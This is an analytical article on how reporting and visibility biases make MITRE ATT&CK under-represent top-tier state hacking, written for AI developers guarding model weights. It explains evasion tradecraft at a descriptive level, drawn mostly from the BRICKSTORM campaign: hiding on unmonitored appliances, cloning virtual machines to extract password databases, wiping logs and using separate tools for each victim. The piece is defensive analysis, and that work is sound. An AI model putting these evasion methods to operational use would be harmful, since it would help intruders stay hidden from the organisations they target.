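# Reporting and visibility bias in MITRE ATT&amp;CK, and what it means for AI developers facing the most capable states

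## What ATT&amp;CK is and how an intrusion comes to be recorded in it

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what intruders do inside computer networks. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains it and lets anyone use it. ATT&CK stands for Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge. Each entry describes one kind of behaviour, such as stealing passwords from a computer's memory, and links it to attackers who have used it, citing the reports that document the use. Security teams use the catalogue to decide which attacks to prepare for, compare products, and test whether their monitoring would catch an intruder. According to MITRE (2026), the catalogue's users range from small organisations to companies in the top ten of the Fortune 500.

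Most of the evidence in ATT&CK comes from threat reports, which are published accounts of an intrusion or an attacker, usually by a security company, a government agency or a research group. An intrusion leads to no threat report if nobody detects it, or if the victim finds it and does not disclose it. The catalogue is therefore a sample of what attackers do, and some attackers are much more likely than others to appear in it.

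This matters most to defenders who worry about the most capable attackers, including companies that develop advanced AI. A state that copied a model's weights (the learned parameters that hold its abilities) would have the model without paying to train it, and could run it without the developer's restrictions. A company that plans its defences from ATT&CK needs to know how much of the most capable states' activity the catalogue could contain.

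### Tactics, techniques and procedures

*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains how the catalogue describes attacks using tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, such as getting into a network, staying there, obtaining passwords, moving to other machines or carrying data out. A technique is a general way of reaching such a goal, and many techniques divide into narrower sub-techniques. A procedure is the specific way a particular attacker carried out a technique or sub-technique.

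MITRE's example of a procedure involves APT28, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. On a Windows computer, a process called LSASS handles logins and keeps passwords or their equivalents in memory. APT28 uses PowerShell, Windows' own scripting tool, to insert code into that process and read them out. In ATT&CK the tactic is Credential Access, the technique is OS Credential Dumping, and the sub-technique is LSASS Memory. The same procedure also belongs under PowerShell and Process Injection, so one action by one attacker can supply evidence for three entries.

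Besides behaviours, ATT&CK has pages for groups, software and campaigns. A group is a named cluster of intrusions that analysts believe are the work of one actor. Security companies often define these clusters differently and give them different names, and MITRE tries to list the overlapping names together. Software covers both malware and the legitimate or freely available tools that attackers use, such as Mimikatz, which extracts Windows passwords. A campaign is a set of intrusions over a limited period with a common target or aim.

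Much of the information is in the links between these pages, and a link can be missing even when both pages exist. MITRE can describe the LSASS Memory technique once it has good evidence that attackers read passwords that way, but it needs a source about APT28 to link the technique to that group. If a technique is missing from the page of a state's hacking group, a defender can conclude only that the page does not cite a source that links the group to it.

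### Origin and size

ATT&CK began as a training aid. In 2010 MITRE set up the Fort Meade Experiment, in which researchers worked inside a live part of its own corporate network. Strom and colleagues describe periodic games that assumed an intruder had already got in. One team imitated known attackers, and another searched the telemetry (logs and sensor data from the machines) for signs of them. MITRE judged success mainly by asking "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" To answer that, both teams needed a common list of that behaviour. MITRE drew up the first version in September 2013, mainly for Windows networks, and released it to the public in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

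The techniques in ATT&CK are "documented" in the sense that real attackers have reportedly used them. A list of such techniques is enough for a rehearsal, and it keeps the defenders away from far-fetched scenarios. The list does not have to be complete, and its designers have never claimed that it is. Strom and colleagues state that ATT&CK is not an exhaustive list of ways to attack software, and that no organisation should expect to cover every technique in it.

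The catalogue has grown a good deal since. By April 2018 its section for enterprise networks held 219 techniques. MITRE released version 20 on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's October *Updates* (2026), the enterprise section now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, and there are separate sections for mobile devices and industrial control systems. Across all three, ATT&CK has pages for 182 groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns. The new campaigns include attacks on American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

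These totals are a poor measure of how fast attackers' repertoires have grown. MITRE added Mac and Linux systems in 2017 and cloud services in 2019, and each addition brought in behaviour that attackers may have practised for years. The number of techniques has hardly changed since 2018 because MITRE reorganised the catalogue in 2020, introducing sub-techniques partly to keep that number manageable. Even the list of tactics depends on editorial choices. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April record that version 19 split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

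### Five biases in the reports

MITRE's own staff warn users against treating threat reports as a census. In MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings*, an appeal to companies to send in raw detections, the ATT&CK team lists five biases in the public reporting on which the catalogue rests:

- Novelty bias: analysts report new techniques, and old techniques in the hands of new actors, while they pass over the run-of-the-mill ones that attackers use again and again.
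- Visibility bias: the organisations that publish can see certain techniques and not others, and responders in the middle of an intrusion see different things from those who reconstruct it afterwards.
- Producer bias: some organisations publish far more than others, and their customers may not resemble the rest of the world.
- Victim bias: certain types of victim are likelier than others to report an intrusion, or to have someone else report on it.
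- Availability bias: authors more often include the techniques that come easily to mind.

The team still calls threat reports the foundation of ATT&CK, with good reason, because a sound report establishes that a particular attacker used a particular technique. However, the number of reports that mention a technique does not measure how common it is.

All five are forms of selection bias, the error that arises when the cases observed differ systematically from those that are not. Visibility bias affects what observers discover. The other four mostly affect what observers then write up and publish, and together they are usually called reporting bias. MITRE describes visibility bias in terms of what a company's sensors can detect and at what stage responders arrive, and its list hardly mentions the attacker's own conduct. A skilled intruder further limits what can be seen by choosing techniques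 that leave few traces and deleting the traces that remain, so a security company with the same sensors on the same network may see one attacker well and another hardly at all.

### RAND's categories of attacker

RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a scale of skill and resources in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a guide to protecting AI models from theft. After consulting experts, RAND divided hacking operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind each operation. The numbers in the definitions are rough upper limits. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the definitions in full and built on them.

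| Category | People and time | Budget | What the attackers start with | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some professional expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks by more experienced hackers |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority work |
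| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; or, for an insider, far fewer resources but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
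| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to develop | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

A top-tier state operation means one in OC5, which has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of one in OC4. Each category includes the capacities of the ones below it, so an OC5 team can send an ordinary phishing email if that is enough. Many of the techniques in ATT&CK are therefore available to such a team, whether or not anyone has seen it use them.

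RAND's scale is awkward to combine with ATT&CK because it sorts operations, whereas ATT&CK sorts attackers. RAND estimates that the top states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 operations are few by definition. If the same service carries out both kinds and analysts give them the same group name, one ATT&CK page holds the evidence for both, and most of it will probably come from the OC4 operations. A long, detailed page for a state's group may therefore contain no evidence of how that state behaves when it spends a billion dollars on one target.

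### The chain of filters

An intruder's action has to pass three filters before it appears in ATT&CK. Take the theft of passwords from LSASS again. Someone has to discover the intrusion and have enough telemetry to reconstruct this part of it; a victim who learns of a break-in from a ransom note may never find out how the attacker got the passwords. Then somebody has to publish a report that includes the detail. Finally MITRE has to accept the report under its rules for sources and map the detail to the right entry. Call the result a record, meaning one use of a technique that someone has documented and MITRE has mapped. The chance q that a single use of a technique leads to a record is the product of three probabilities:

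q = P(detected) × P(published, given detected) × P(admitted and mapped, given published)

If attackers use the technique N times, the expected number of records is Nq. The chance that a single use leaves no record is 1 − q. If the uses are independent of one another, the chance that none of the N leaves a record is (1 − q)^N, and so the chance of at least one record is

1 − (1 − q)^N

Nobody knows the true values for any attacker, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose criminals use a technique 10,000 times in a given period and a top-tier state uses it 200 times.

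| Invented figures | Criminals | Top-tier state |
|---|---|---|
| True uses, N | 10,000 | 200 |
| P(detected) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| P(published, given detected) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| P(admitted and mapped, given published) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a record per use, q | 0.01 | 0.00125 |
| Expected records, Nq | 100 | 0.25 |
| Chance of at least one record | practically 100% | 22% |

The criminals use the technique 50 times as often as the state, but their expected records outnumber the state's by 400 to 1. The extra factor of eight is the ratio between the two values of q. Detection raises the criminals' chance of being recorded, relative to the state's, by a factor of ten, and publication raises it by a factor of two. Admission lowers it by a factor of two and a half, because the example gives the state better odds of admission. That choice has some basis in practice, since Strom and colleagues say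 that ATT&CK focuses primarily on the persistent, targeted groups that are often states' own hackers, though it also includes some criminal groups.

The state is nearly invisible partly because secrecy lowers its q and partly because it uses the technique less often than the criminals do. If its q were 0.01, like the criminals', its 200 uses would lead to two expected records and an 87% chance of at least one. Two records against the criminals' hundred would still look like a minor habit, but a defender would probably know that the state had the technique. The state's lower q reduces the chance of at least one record to 22%.

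### What a missing entry is worth

A defender who finds no link between this state and this technique has only weak evidence that the state never used it. The link would certainly be missing if the state had never used the technique (leaving aside mistaken reports), but it would also be missing 78% of the time if the state had used it 200 times. A defender who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability of use from 50% to about 44%.

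For the criminals, however, the same reasoning makes a gap in the catalogue almost conclusive evidence that they had not used the technique 10,000 times. If they had, the chance of no record at all would be less than one in 10^43.

When q is small, it takes about 3/q uses for the chance of at least one record to reach 95%. That is roughly 300 uses at the criminals' q and 2,400 at the state's. A missing entry is good evidence against heavy use by an attacker whom defenders usually catch and write about. But for an attacker with a very low q, it rules out almost nothing the attacker would plausibly do, because OC5 operations are rare to begin with.

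RAND compiled 38 ways an attacker could steal a model's weights and looked for a documented real-world case of each. It found no public evidence for a small number of advanced methods, but kept them on the list because several experts testified that some states had used them. If the experts are right, a list limited to public cases would have left out methods that states use.

### Where the arithmetic is too simple

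The formula assumes that each use is recorded or missed independently, but investigators who find an intrusion often uncover a whole series of actions, and when they miss it they miss all of them. Suppose the state's 200 uses fall into ten operations of twenty uses each, and each operation passes all three filters or fails as a whole, with the same 0.00125 probability of passing. The expected number of records stays at 0.25, because each rare discovery now adds twenty records, but the chance of any record falls from 22% to about 1.2%. Such clustering further weakens the evidence from a missing entry. It also means a single discovery can add twenty records to a page that had been empty for years.

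An attacker's q also varies by technique. Strom and colleagues note that defenders need real-time telemetry on running processes to detect process injection effectively, and that investigators who arrive later can recover some variants only if the timing is right. They add that detection may not be possible at all for some techniques. A group's page will therefore tend to show the techniques that are easier to detect, and two techniques that the group uses equally often can have very different numbers of records.

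The state's chance of publication is the most disputable figure in the example. It is set at 0.05, half that of the criminals, but novelty bias would push it up, because a security company gets a better story from catching a famous intelligence service than from catching another criminal group. If analysts published half of the state activity they detected, q would rise to 0.0125, above the criminals' 0.01, and the chance of at least one record would be 92%. With the other invented figures unchanged, the break-even chance of publication is 0.4. Above that, ATT&CK would over-represent the state relative to the criminals, per use.

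The limited testimony available suggests a much lower figure. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials who specialise in information security. It reports that many of the national security experts said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that an analysis based only on detected operations would systematically underestimate how feasible and how frequent advanced methods are. Outsiders cannot check this testimony, and it does not quite measure the second filter, since an official may know of an attack because a friendly service carried it out, even if the victim never noticed.

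## Which intrusions are detected

Whether anyone notices an intrusion depends largely on what the intruder wants. A ransomware gang encrypts the victim's files and sells the key, so it has to tell the victim what it has done. A denial-of-service attack floods a website with traffic until it stops working, so every customer who tries to use the site notices. Spies try to stay hidden, because a stolen plan is worth less once its owner knows about the theft, and an undetected spy can go on reading new documents for years.

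Security specialists divide the harm an attacker can do into three kinds. Attacks on confidentiality expose information, attacks on integrity alter it, and attacks on availability stop people from using their systems or data. Victims can hardly miss an attack on availability, but copied information looks the same as before.

### Who tells the victim

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes yearly figures on how its clients learn of intrusions. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigation in 2025.

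| Who first told the victim or found the evidence | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

In ransomware cases, victims most often learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Outsiders, often government agencies or security companies, told the victim in only 15% of ransomware cases, compared with 34% of all cases, so their share of the remaining cases must be higher than 34%. These outsiders tend to recognise an attacker from traces they have seen elsewhere, so they have little to recognise when a state builds separate tools and servers for a single target.

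Dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery, differs just as sharply. The median across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, but it was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. These workers don't need to break in because their employers give them accounts, and they keep their salaries only while they remain undetected. This suggests that an intruder with a reason to stay hidden and a plausible account can last for months without exceptional technical skill.

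### Delay as a clue to what is missing

In *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity* (2024), Harry Oppenheimer, a political scientist at the University of California, used such differences in delay to reason about unreported attacks. He started from existing datasets of cyberattacks by or against the governments of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. He added the date of each attack, the date the media first reported it, and the characteristics of the attackers and their techniques.

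Oppenheimer then fitted survival models, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. Here, an attack "survives" as long as it stays out of the news. The models estimate how likely a still-hidden attack is to reach the news in the next short interval, and how that likelihood varies with the attack's features. He found that the delay before an attack reached the news depended on whether the attacker was a state and on whether the attack targeted confidentiality, integrity or availability.

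He infers from this that unreported attacks probably resemble the reported ones that took longest to surface, because kinds of attack that surface slowly are more likely to still be hidden at any given moment. He concludes that unreported attacks are least likely to be the work of non-state actors or to target availability.

Oppenheimer is mainly concerned with scholars of international relations, who debate how much restraint states show in cyberspace. If they count only publicly known attacks, they may mistake secrecy for restraint. Readers of ATT&CK can make the same mistake when they take a short page about a state's hacking group as a sign that the group does little.

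### When the inference fails

The argument works well for attacks that are merely slow to surface. It is weaker for attacks that never will. Suppose that a share c of some kind of attack stays hidden for good, and that the rest surface at a constant rate λ. After a time t, the share still missing is

c + (1 − c)e^(−λt)

The delays of reported attacks can be used to estimate λ but not c, because the permanently hidden attacks never enter the data.

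An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 acts of state espionage and 10,000 criminal attacks on availability all happened three years ago. On average, the espionage surfaces after two years and the criminal attacks after three months.

| Share of criminal attacks that stay hidden for good | State attacks still missing | Criminal attacks still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 223 | practically none |
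| 10% | 223 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 223 | 3,000 |

In the first row, Oppenheimer's inference is right, and nearly all the missing attacks are by states. In the second, a tenth of the criminals' victims pay the ransom and tell nobody. Most missing attacks are then criminal, although a state attack is still more likely to be missing than a criminal one (22% against 10%). In the third row, a criminal attack is more likely to be missing than a state attack. The attacks that surfaced have the same delays in all three rows, so no survival model could tell the rows apart.

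The inference can thus fail when victims quietly pay ransoms, though this is a problem of publication more than detection. It does limited damage to ATT&CK, because criminals reuse techniques, and one that a victim keeps quiet about will probably appear in another victim's report. The share of state operations that never become public matters more. If that share is large, Oppenheimer is right about the direction of the bias, and the bias is larger than the delays suggest.

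A long delay can also have causes other than a careful attacker. A team from two Australian universities studied breach notices that companies must file with the attorneys general of eight American states. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*, companies disclosed 90% of breaches affecting fewer than 250 people within a year, while larger breaches took up to 18 months to reach a similar share. Better concealment might explain the difference, but so might the extra work of investigating a large breach. The more Oppenheimer's delays reflect investigation, or an official's decision about when to speak, the less reliable they are as a guide to what stays hidden.

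His sample of Five Eyes governments is a further limit, because they have some of the world's best-equipped security agencies and journalists follow them closely. A private company without either kind of scrutiny could miss attacks that a ministry would catch.

The most serious difficulty for ATT&CK users is that Oppenheimer's categories, which are state or non-state and the type of harm, are broader than techniques. It is reasonable to assume that a pattern in those categories among attacks discovered late also holds for the missing attacks. It is much riskier to assume that both groups used the same techniques, because the choice of technique may be why investigators eventually found one group and not the other.

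### Why dwell time understates the problem

Dwell time can be measured only for discovered intrusions. Statisticians call an observation censored when they know that a duration has passed a certain point but don't know its full length, as with the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a study closes. Undiscovered intrusions are a worse problem than censored observations, because nobody knows to include them in the data.

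The resulting error can be large. Suppose a group breaks into new networks at a steady rate for three years, each intrusion has the same chance of discovery every day, and discovery takes three years on average. By the end of the period, defenders will have found 37% of the intrusions. Their average dwell time will be about ten months, less than a third of the true average, because an intrusion that began a year before the end of the period will have been found only if its dwell time was under a year.

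Mandiant's sample also misses very short intrusions, because a company whose own staff evict an intruder within an hour has little reason to hire outside investigators. The 122-day median therefore describes only the espionage cases that reached Mandiant. It could be too high or too low for all the espionage that companies discover, but it is probably too low for espionage as a whole, including intrusions that nobody discovers.

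Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret, because the median dwell time goes up when defenders get better at finding old intrusions. The median rose from 11 days to 14, which *M-Trends 2026* links to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, twice the share of the year before. In the same report, Jurgen Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting arm, gives more weight to attackers' growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. The rise is consistent with both explanations.

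Insurers have long faced a version of this problem. They must set money aside for claims that are "incurred but not reported", where the damage has happened but the customer has not yet filed. A common method, the chain ladder, assumes that this year's claims will arrive at the same pace as those of earlier years. UNSW BusinessThink reports that the Australian team found the pace had slowed. Among California breaches affecting more than 500 residents, 65% of the incidents from early 2012 had reached the regulator after two quarters, but it took three quarters to reach that share for incidents from late 2021. The researchers warn that the chain ladder may therefore produce estimates that are too low.

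In *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023) applied a more elaborate correction for late reports to databases of cyber losses, the largest of which held 111,253 incidents. The corrected number of incidents rose much faster than the raw number. The raw data therefore undercount incidents in recent years, and the same should be true of any catalogue built from incident reports. However, such corrections use the delays seen so far to estimate how many incidents will eventually be reported, so they don't account for incidents that never are.

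### BRICKSTORM

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), which Google published in September 2025, describes an espionage campaign in which the intruders stayed undetected for an average of 393 days. Google attributes the campaign to a group it calls UNC5221 and to closely related groups, all with suspected links to China. From March 2025, Google's investigators found the group's BRICKSTORM malware at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return at will, and it can also relay the intruder's traffic into the rest of the network.

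The group put it where few defenders look. Most companies rely on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on laptops and servers that records which programs start and what they do. Firewalls, remote-access gateways and many other appliances cannot run EDR. Yoder and colleagues add that companies often keep poor inventories of these devices, do not monitor them, and leave them out of central logs.

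The intruders typically moved from such an appliance to VMware vCenter, which administrators use to manage a company's virtual machines. They logged in with valid credentials, probably captured on the appliance. In at least two cases they cloned the virtual machines of key systems, such as the domain controllers that check logins on a Windows network. The original machines probably ran security software, but the intruders never switched on the clones, so the security software on them never started. They opened a clone's disk as a set of files and could copy the password database from it. In one log that Google published, an intruder deleted the clone 28 minutes after starting to make it.

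They were careful in other ways too. Investigators never saw the group use the same malware sample or control domain against two victims, so a list of malicious domains from one case was of little use in the next. At one company, after the investigation had begun, the intruders installed a copy of the malware set to stay inactive until a date months away. In several cases they had removed the malware, and investigators found it only in old backups.

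Many of these intrusions were finally exposed by knowledge gained from others. Google published detection rules that match BRICKSTORM's code and a script that searches for it, and several of its customers found the malware by running such rules over their backups. Such discoveries come in clusters because the first one shows thousands of companies what to look for, whereas earlier victims have to notice something odd without help. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expected companies to keep finding traces for at least two more years. The average of 393 days excludes those later finds.

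Two later accounts support this. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a joint report by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes an intrusion that CISA investigated and attributes it to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. The intruders had access to the victim from at least 11 April 2024 to at least 3 September 2025, a period of at least 510 days.

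The security company Volexity published another case in 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a client called in Volexity in September 2025, and the company found BRICKSTORM on a file-storage appliance. The intruders had entered at least 18 months earlier, so the break-in became public more than two years after it happened. After the first clean-up, they returned, used stolen administrator credentials to reach the firewall, and installed two more pieces of malware on another storage device.

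This campaign probably does not belong in RAND's top category, OC5. Its operators attacked many organisations with versions of one tool, so defenders had many chances to find it and could share what they learned. An OC5 operation could use tools made for a single target, and discoveries by other victims would not help that target detect them.

### What investigators cannot reconstruct

The first probability in the chain of filters covers both finding the intrusion and reconstructing the step in question, so it is itself a product:

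P(detected) = P(intrusion found) × P(step reconstructed, given that the intrusion is found)

If defenders find half of a state's intrusions and can reconstruct a particular step in only a tenth of those, P(detected) for that step is 0.05, the figure assumed earlier for the top-tier state.

The simplest cause is that many companies delete their logs after 90 days. If an intruder stays for 14 days, the logs cover the whole intrusion. If the intruder stays for 122 days, the espionage median, the logs for the first 32 days are gone, including those of the break-in. With 90-day logs, investigators would therefore lose the records of entry in at least half of Mandiant's espionage cases. In a 393-day intrusion, they would lose more than three quarters of the records. Yoder and colleagues had this problem. They established that the group had exploited a previously unknown flaw in at least one case,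 but in many others the evidence of entry no longer existed.

The gap also appears in the government agencies' mapping of the case to ATT&CK. The intruders used a web shell, a small program that runs commands sent through a web page, on one of the victim's public-facing servers. The agencies do not know how or when it got there, or how the intruders obtained the credentials for a second account, which they used to enter the internal network. The appendix that maps the case to ATT&CK has tables for seven tactics, from Persistence to Exfiltration, but none for Initial Access. It also has no table for Lateral Movement, even though the main text describes that movement and labels one of the techniques, so missing evidence does not explain every omission.

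Other steps leave little evidence even on the day they happen:

- Network devices: Kutscher notes that they have little storage and cannot run ordinary security tools, which makes it hard to examine their files or memory afterwards. Intruders can use a device's built-in packet capture to read passwords as they pass through, and may never need to touch a server or laptop that keeps better records.
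- Hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines: according to Mandiant, they often use proprietary operating systems on which EDR does not work. VMware does log the cloning of a machine, but that helps only if the company keeps the log and someone reads it.
- Firmware, the code in a device's chips that starts before the operating system: ordinary monitoring software runs on top of the operating system and has no independent view of what lies beneath. Unless investigators extract the firmware and check it separately, a malicious version looks the same to them as a clean one.
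- Suppliers: a company can rarely inspect another company's machines. In Volexity's case, further investigation showed that the intruders had also infected a firewall at the firm that managed the victim's IT, at around the same time, and had probably come in that way. Had the inquiry stopped at the victim's own network, the account would have begun in the middle.

Intruders can also destroy evidence. Mandiant describes espionage groups that clear system logs and disguise changes to files, which can make it nearly impossible to tell when they took data.

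Discovering more intrusions will not necessarily fill these gaps. If investigators miss a step by chance in one case, they may well catch it in the next. But if the step leaves no usable evidence on the kind of device where it happens, they will keep missing it, and the group's ATT&CK page will grow longer without showing it.

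## Which detected intrusions are published

Investigators who have found an intrusion and worked out how it happened often don't tell outsiders, or wait years to do so. For example, in November 2014 the American security company Symantec published a report on Regin, an espionage program that investigators have linked to the British and American signals intelligence agencies, GCHQ and the NSA. By then several of Symantec's competitors knew about the program, and some had already updated their products to remove it.

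Their explanations for keeping quiet differed. Techdirt's *Security Researchers Withheld Regin Malware Details For 'Global Security' Reasons* (2014) quotes several of them. Symantec's Vikram Thakur said the company had been investigating since the previous year and only then felt comfortable publishing. Costin Raiu of the Russian company Kaspersky said it had tracked Regin for several years and rushed out its report when a journalist's questions suggested a competitor was about to publish. Ronald Prins of the Dutch company Fox-IT, which had removed Regin from the systems of the Belgian phone company Belgacom, said, "We didn't want to interfere with NSA/GCHQ operations." In his essay *Antivirus Companies Should Be More Open About Their Government Malware Discoveries*, Bruce Schneier reports that Mikko Hyppönen of F-Secure said customers had asked him not to discuss what was on their networks.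 Schneier guesses that none of the companies wanted to publish an incomplete picture.

Antivirus software that removed Regin protected its users even though nobody had publicly described what the malware did. MITRE, however, cannot cite a detection rule that exists only inside a product.

### What makes a discovery worth publishing

Security companies give away their public reports and earn their money from products, investigations and subscriptions to private reports. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argue in *A tale of two cybers* (2020) that the public reports are mainly marketing. Customers find it hard to judge how well a company would protect them, so the company shows its skill by analysing an impressive attack.

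One study drew on public statements, earlier research and one formal interview with a threat researcher to derive three criteria for which intrusions security companies publish. The attack should involve something new, such as a zero-day (a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about). The victim should be prominent, and preferably resemble the customers the company hopes to win. The attacker should be well known, and ideally a rival of the country where those customers live. Attacks on activists, journalists and charities usually score poorly on at least two of these criteria, because cheap methods work against these victims and the victims cannot afford expensive protection.

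To test this, Maschmeyer and his co-authors collected public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. They found 629 by companies and 71 by independent research centres such as the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab. Of the commercial reports, 82 (13%) discussed a threat to civil society and only 22 (4%) made it their main subject. Eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. By then, Citizen Lab had detected infrastructure for such spyware in 51 countries.

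When companies attributed an attack on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases (88%). Independent centres named one of those three in only 6 of 17 (35%). The other 11 cases involved governments such as those of Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

Some of the case studies are evidence against the explanation that companies never see attacks on activists because activists rarely buy their sensors. In 2018 the security company Trend Micro reported that a group called Tropic Trooper targeted government, healthcare, transport and high-tech industry. But the report's technical appendix listed a domain that imitated a Tibetan news site, which suggests that Tibetan activists were also targets. In another case, Citizen Lab exposed a phishing campaign against Tibetans that had cost about $1,000 to run. No company had reported on the campaign or the attacker. Six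 months later Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, published a detailed report on the same attacker, whose methods had by then become more sophisticated.

Maschmeyer and colleagues admit that counting reports cannot prove that commercial motives caused the pattern. The independent centres are also biased, because they look for attacks on civil society, and China, Russia and Iran may in fact be the main perpetrators. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that nobody knows how much is missing, because no more objective dataset exists for comparison.

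Private reports offer a partial check on public ones. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined the reports that two leading vendors sent to a paying customer between 2013 and 2018. Civil society was the third most covered sector, after government and finance. If those vendors are typical, the industry sees many attacks on civil society and leaves most of them out of its free reports. The comparison is rough because the customer had bought only some of each vendor's subject areas and the civil society category included international organisations.

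The preference for novelty also affects ATT&CK by leaving simple methods underreported. Of the dataset's 57 commercial reports on APT28, the group linked to Russian military intelligence, only nine mention its phishing for passwords, a simple method it used against many of its targets. A reader who relied on these reports would overestimate how often the group uses advanced methods, and defenders who prepared mainly for those methods could neglect the ordinary ones.

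### Why a striking operation can still go unreported

If companies prefer sophisticated attacks by famous states, the public record ought to contain too many of them. Yet RAND's experts said that most highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Both can be true, because companies choose only among the intrusions that somebody has detected and that they are free to write about. The second filter has two parts:

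P(published, given detected) = P(free to publish, given detected) × P(chosen, given free to publish)

Maschmeyer's three criteria concern only the last factor. A top-tier operation may score very highly on that factor and still have little chance of publication, because a client, a lawyer or a government has already ruled out publishing it. The following figures are invented. Those for the top-tier state multiply to the same 0.05 chance of detection and 0.05 chance of publication as in the earlier example.

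| Invented figures | Cheap phishing of activists | Campaign by a famous state group | Top-tier state operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(detected) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| P(free to publish, given detected) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| P(chosen, given free to publish) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| P(published, given detected) | 0.008 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the operation leads to a report | 0.08% | 3% | 0.25% |

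When these imaginary companies are free to choose, they are 50 times as likely to pick the top-tier operation as the phishing, and twice as likely to pick it as the famous group's campaign. But the famous group's campaign is 12 times as likely as the top-tier operation to end in a report.

Even if marketing appeal led companies to publish every top-tier operation they were free to discuss, the chance of publication would rise only to 0.1. In the earlier comparison with criminals, that chance had to exceed 0.4 for ATT&CK to over-represent the state. The argument therefore depends on how often somebody prevents publication, which is much harder to measure than what companies like to write about.

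Maschmeyer and his co-authors also use "high end" broadly, to include any well-known state group with an unusual method and a prominent victim. Many campaigns of that kind would belong in RAND's OC4, one category below top-tier operations.

### Clients and their lawyers

A company that investigates a break-in usually works for the victim, who can forbid it to publish. In the United States, the victim's lawyers may also prevent anyone from writing a full report. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews about this with 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders and 16 people from the insurance industry.

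A victim with cyber insurance typically calls a hotline, often run by a law firm. The lawyer helps choose the investigators and frequently hires them on the victim's behalf to keep their findings confidential. If customers or shareholders sue, an American court can order the victim to hand over relevant documents, but the law gives some protection to communications that a lawyer needs to give legal advice and to material prepared for a lawsuit. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, a companion article by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), traces lawyers' dominant role partly to their supposed ability to secure this protection.

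That ability is now in doubt, after rulings that forced victims to disclose such reports. Lawyers repeatedly mentioned the ruling over a breach at the bank Capital One. One lawyer said that investigators wrote a report in about three quarters of cases before that ruling, but now did so in at most a quarter. An investigator said that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. When there is a report, lawyers may edit it line by line. One investigator described a long argument over whether a report could include the words "the server was vulnerable".

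These percentages are individual practitioners' estimates, and the interviews covered mainly American practice. The estimates agree with the experience of one of the largest American cyber insurers, which saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. Several participants defended the lawyers, arguing that spoken advice worked just as well and that investigators' written recommendations were often obvious or amounted to a sales pitch. Spoken advice may be enough to repair the victim's network, but it is of little help to an analyst reconstructing the attack a year later.

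When the attackers are ordinary criminals, other victims' reports can make up for much of this loss, as they can when victims pay ransoms quietly. Investigators can also combine their cases without naming clients, as Mandiant does in its yearly figures. The loss is much harder to make up when an operation has a single target, because no other victim can report it and a detailed description may identify the client even without a name.

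### Intelligence for sale

Companies also withhold discoveries because they can sell them. The market leaders that Bouwman and colleagues studied charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Most vendors publish a small fraction of their private reports as advertising, but leave out the indicators (traces such as the addresses of an attacker's servers or the fingerprints of its files). Vendors also vet their customers so that attackers cannot easily learn they have been detected, which a public report would reveal.

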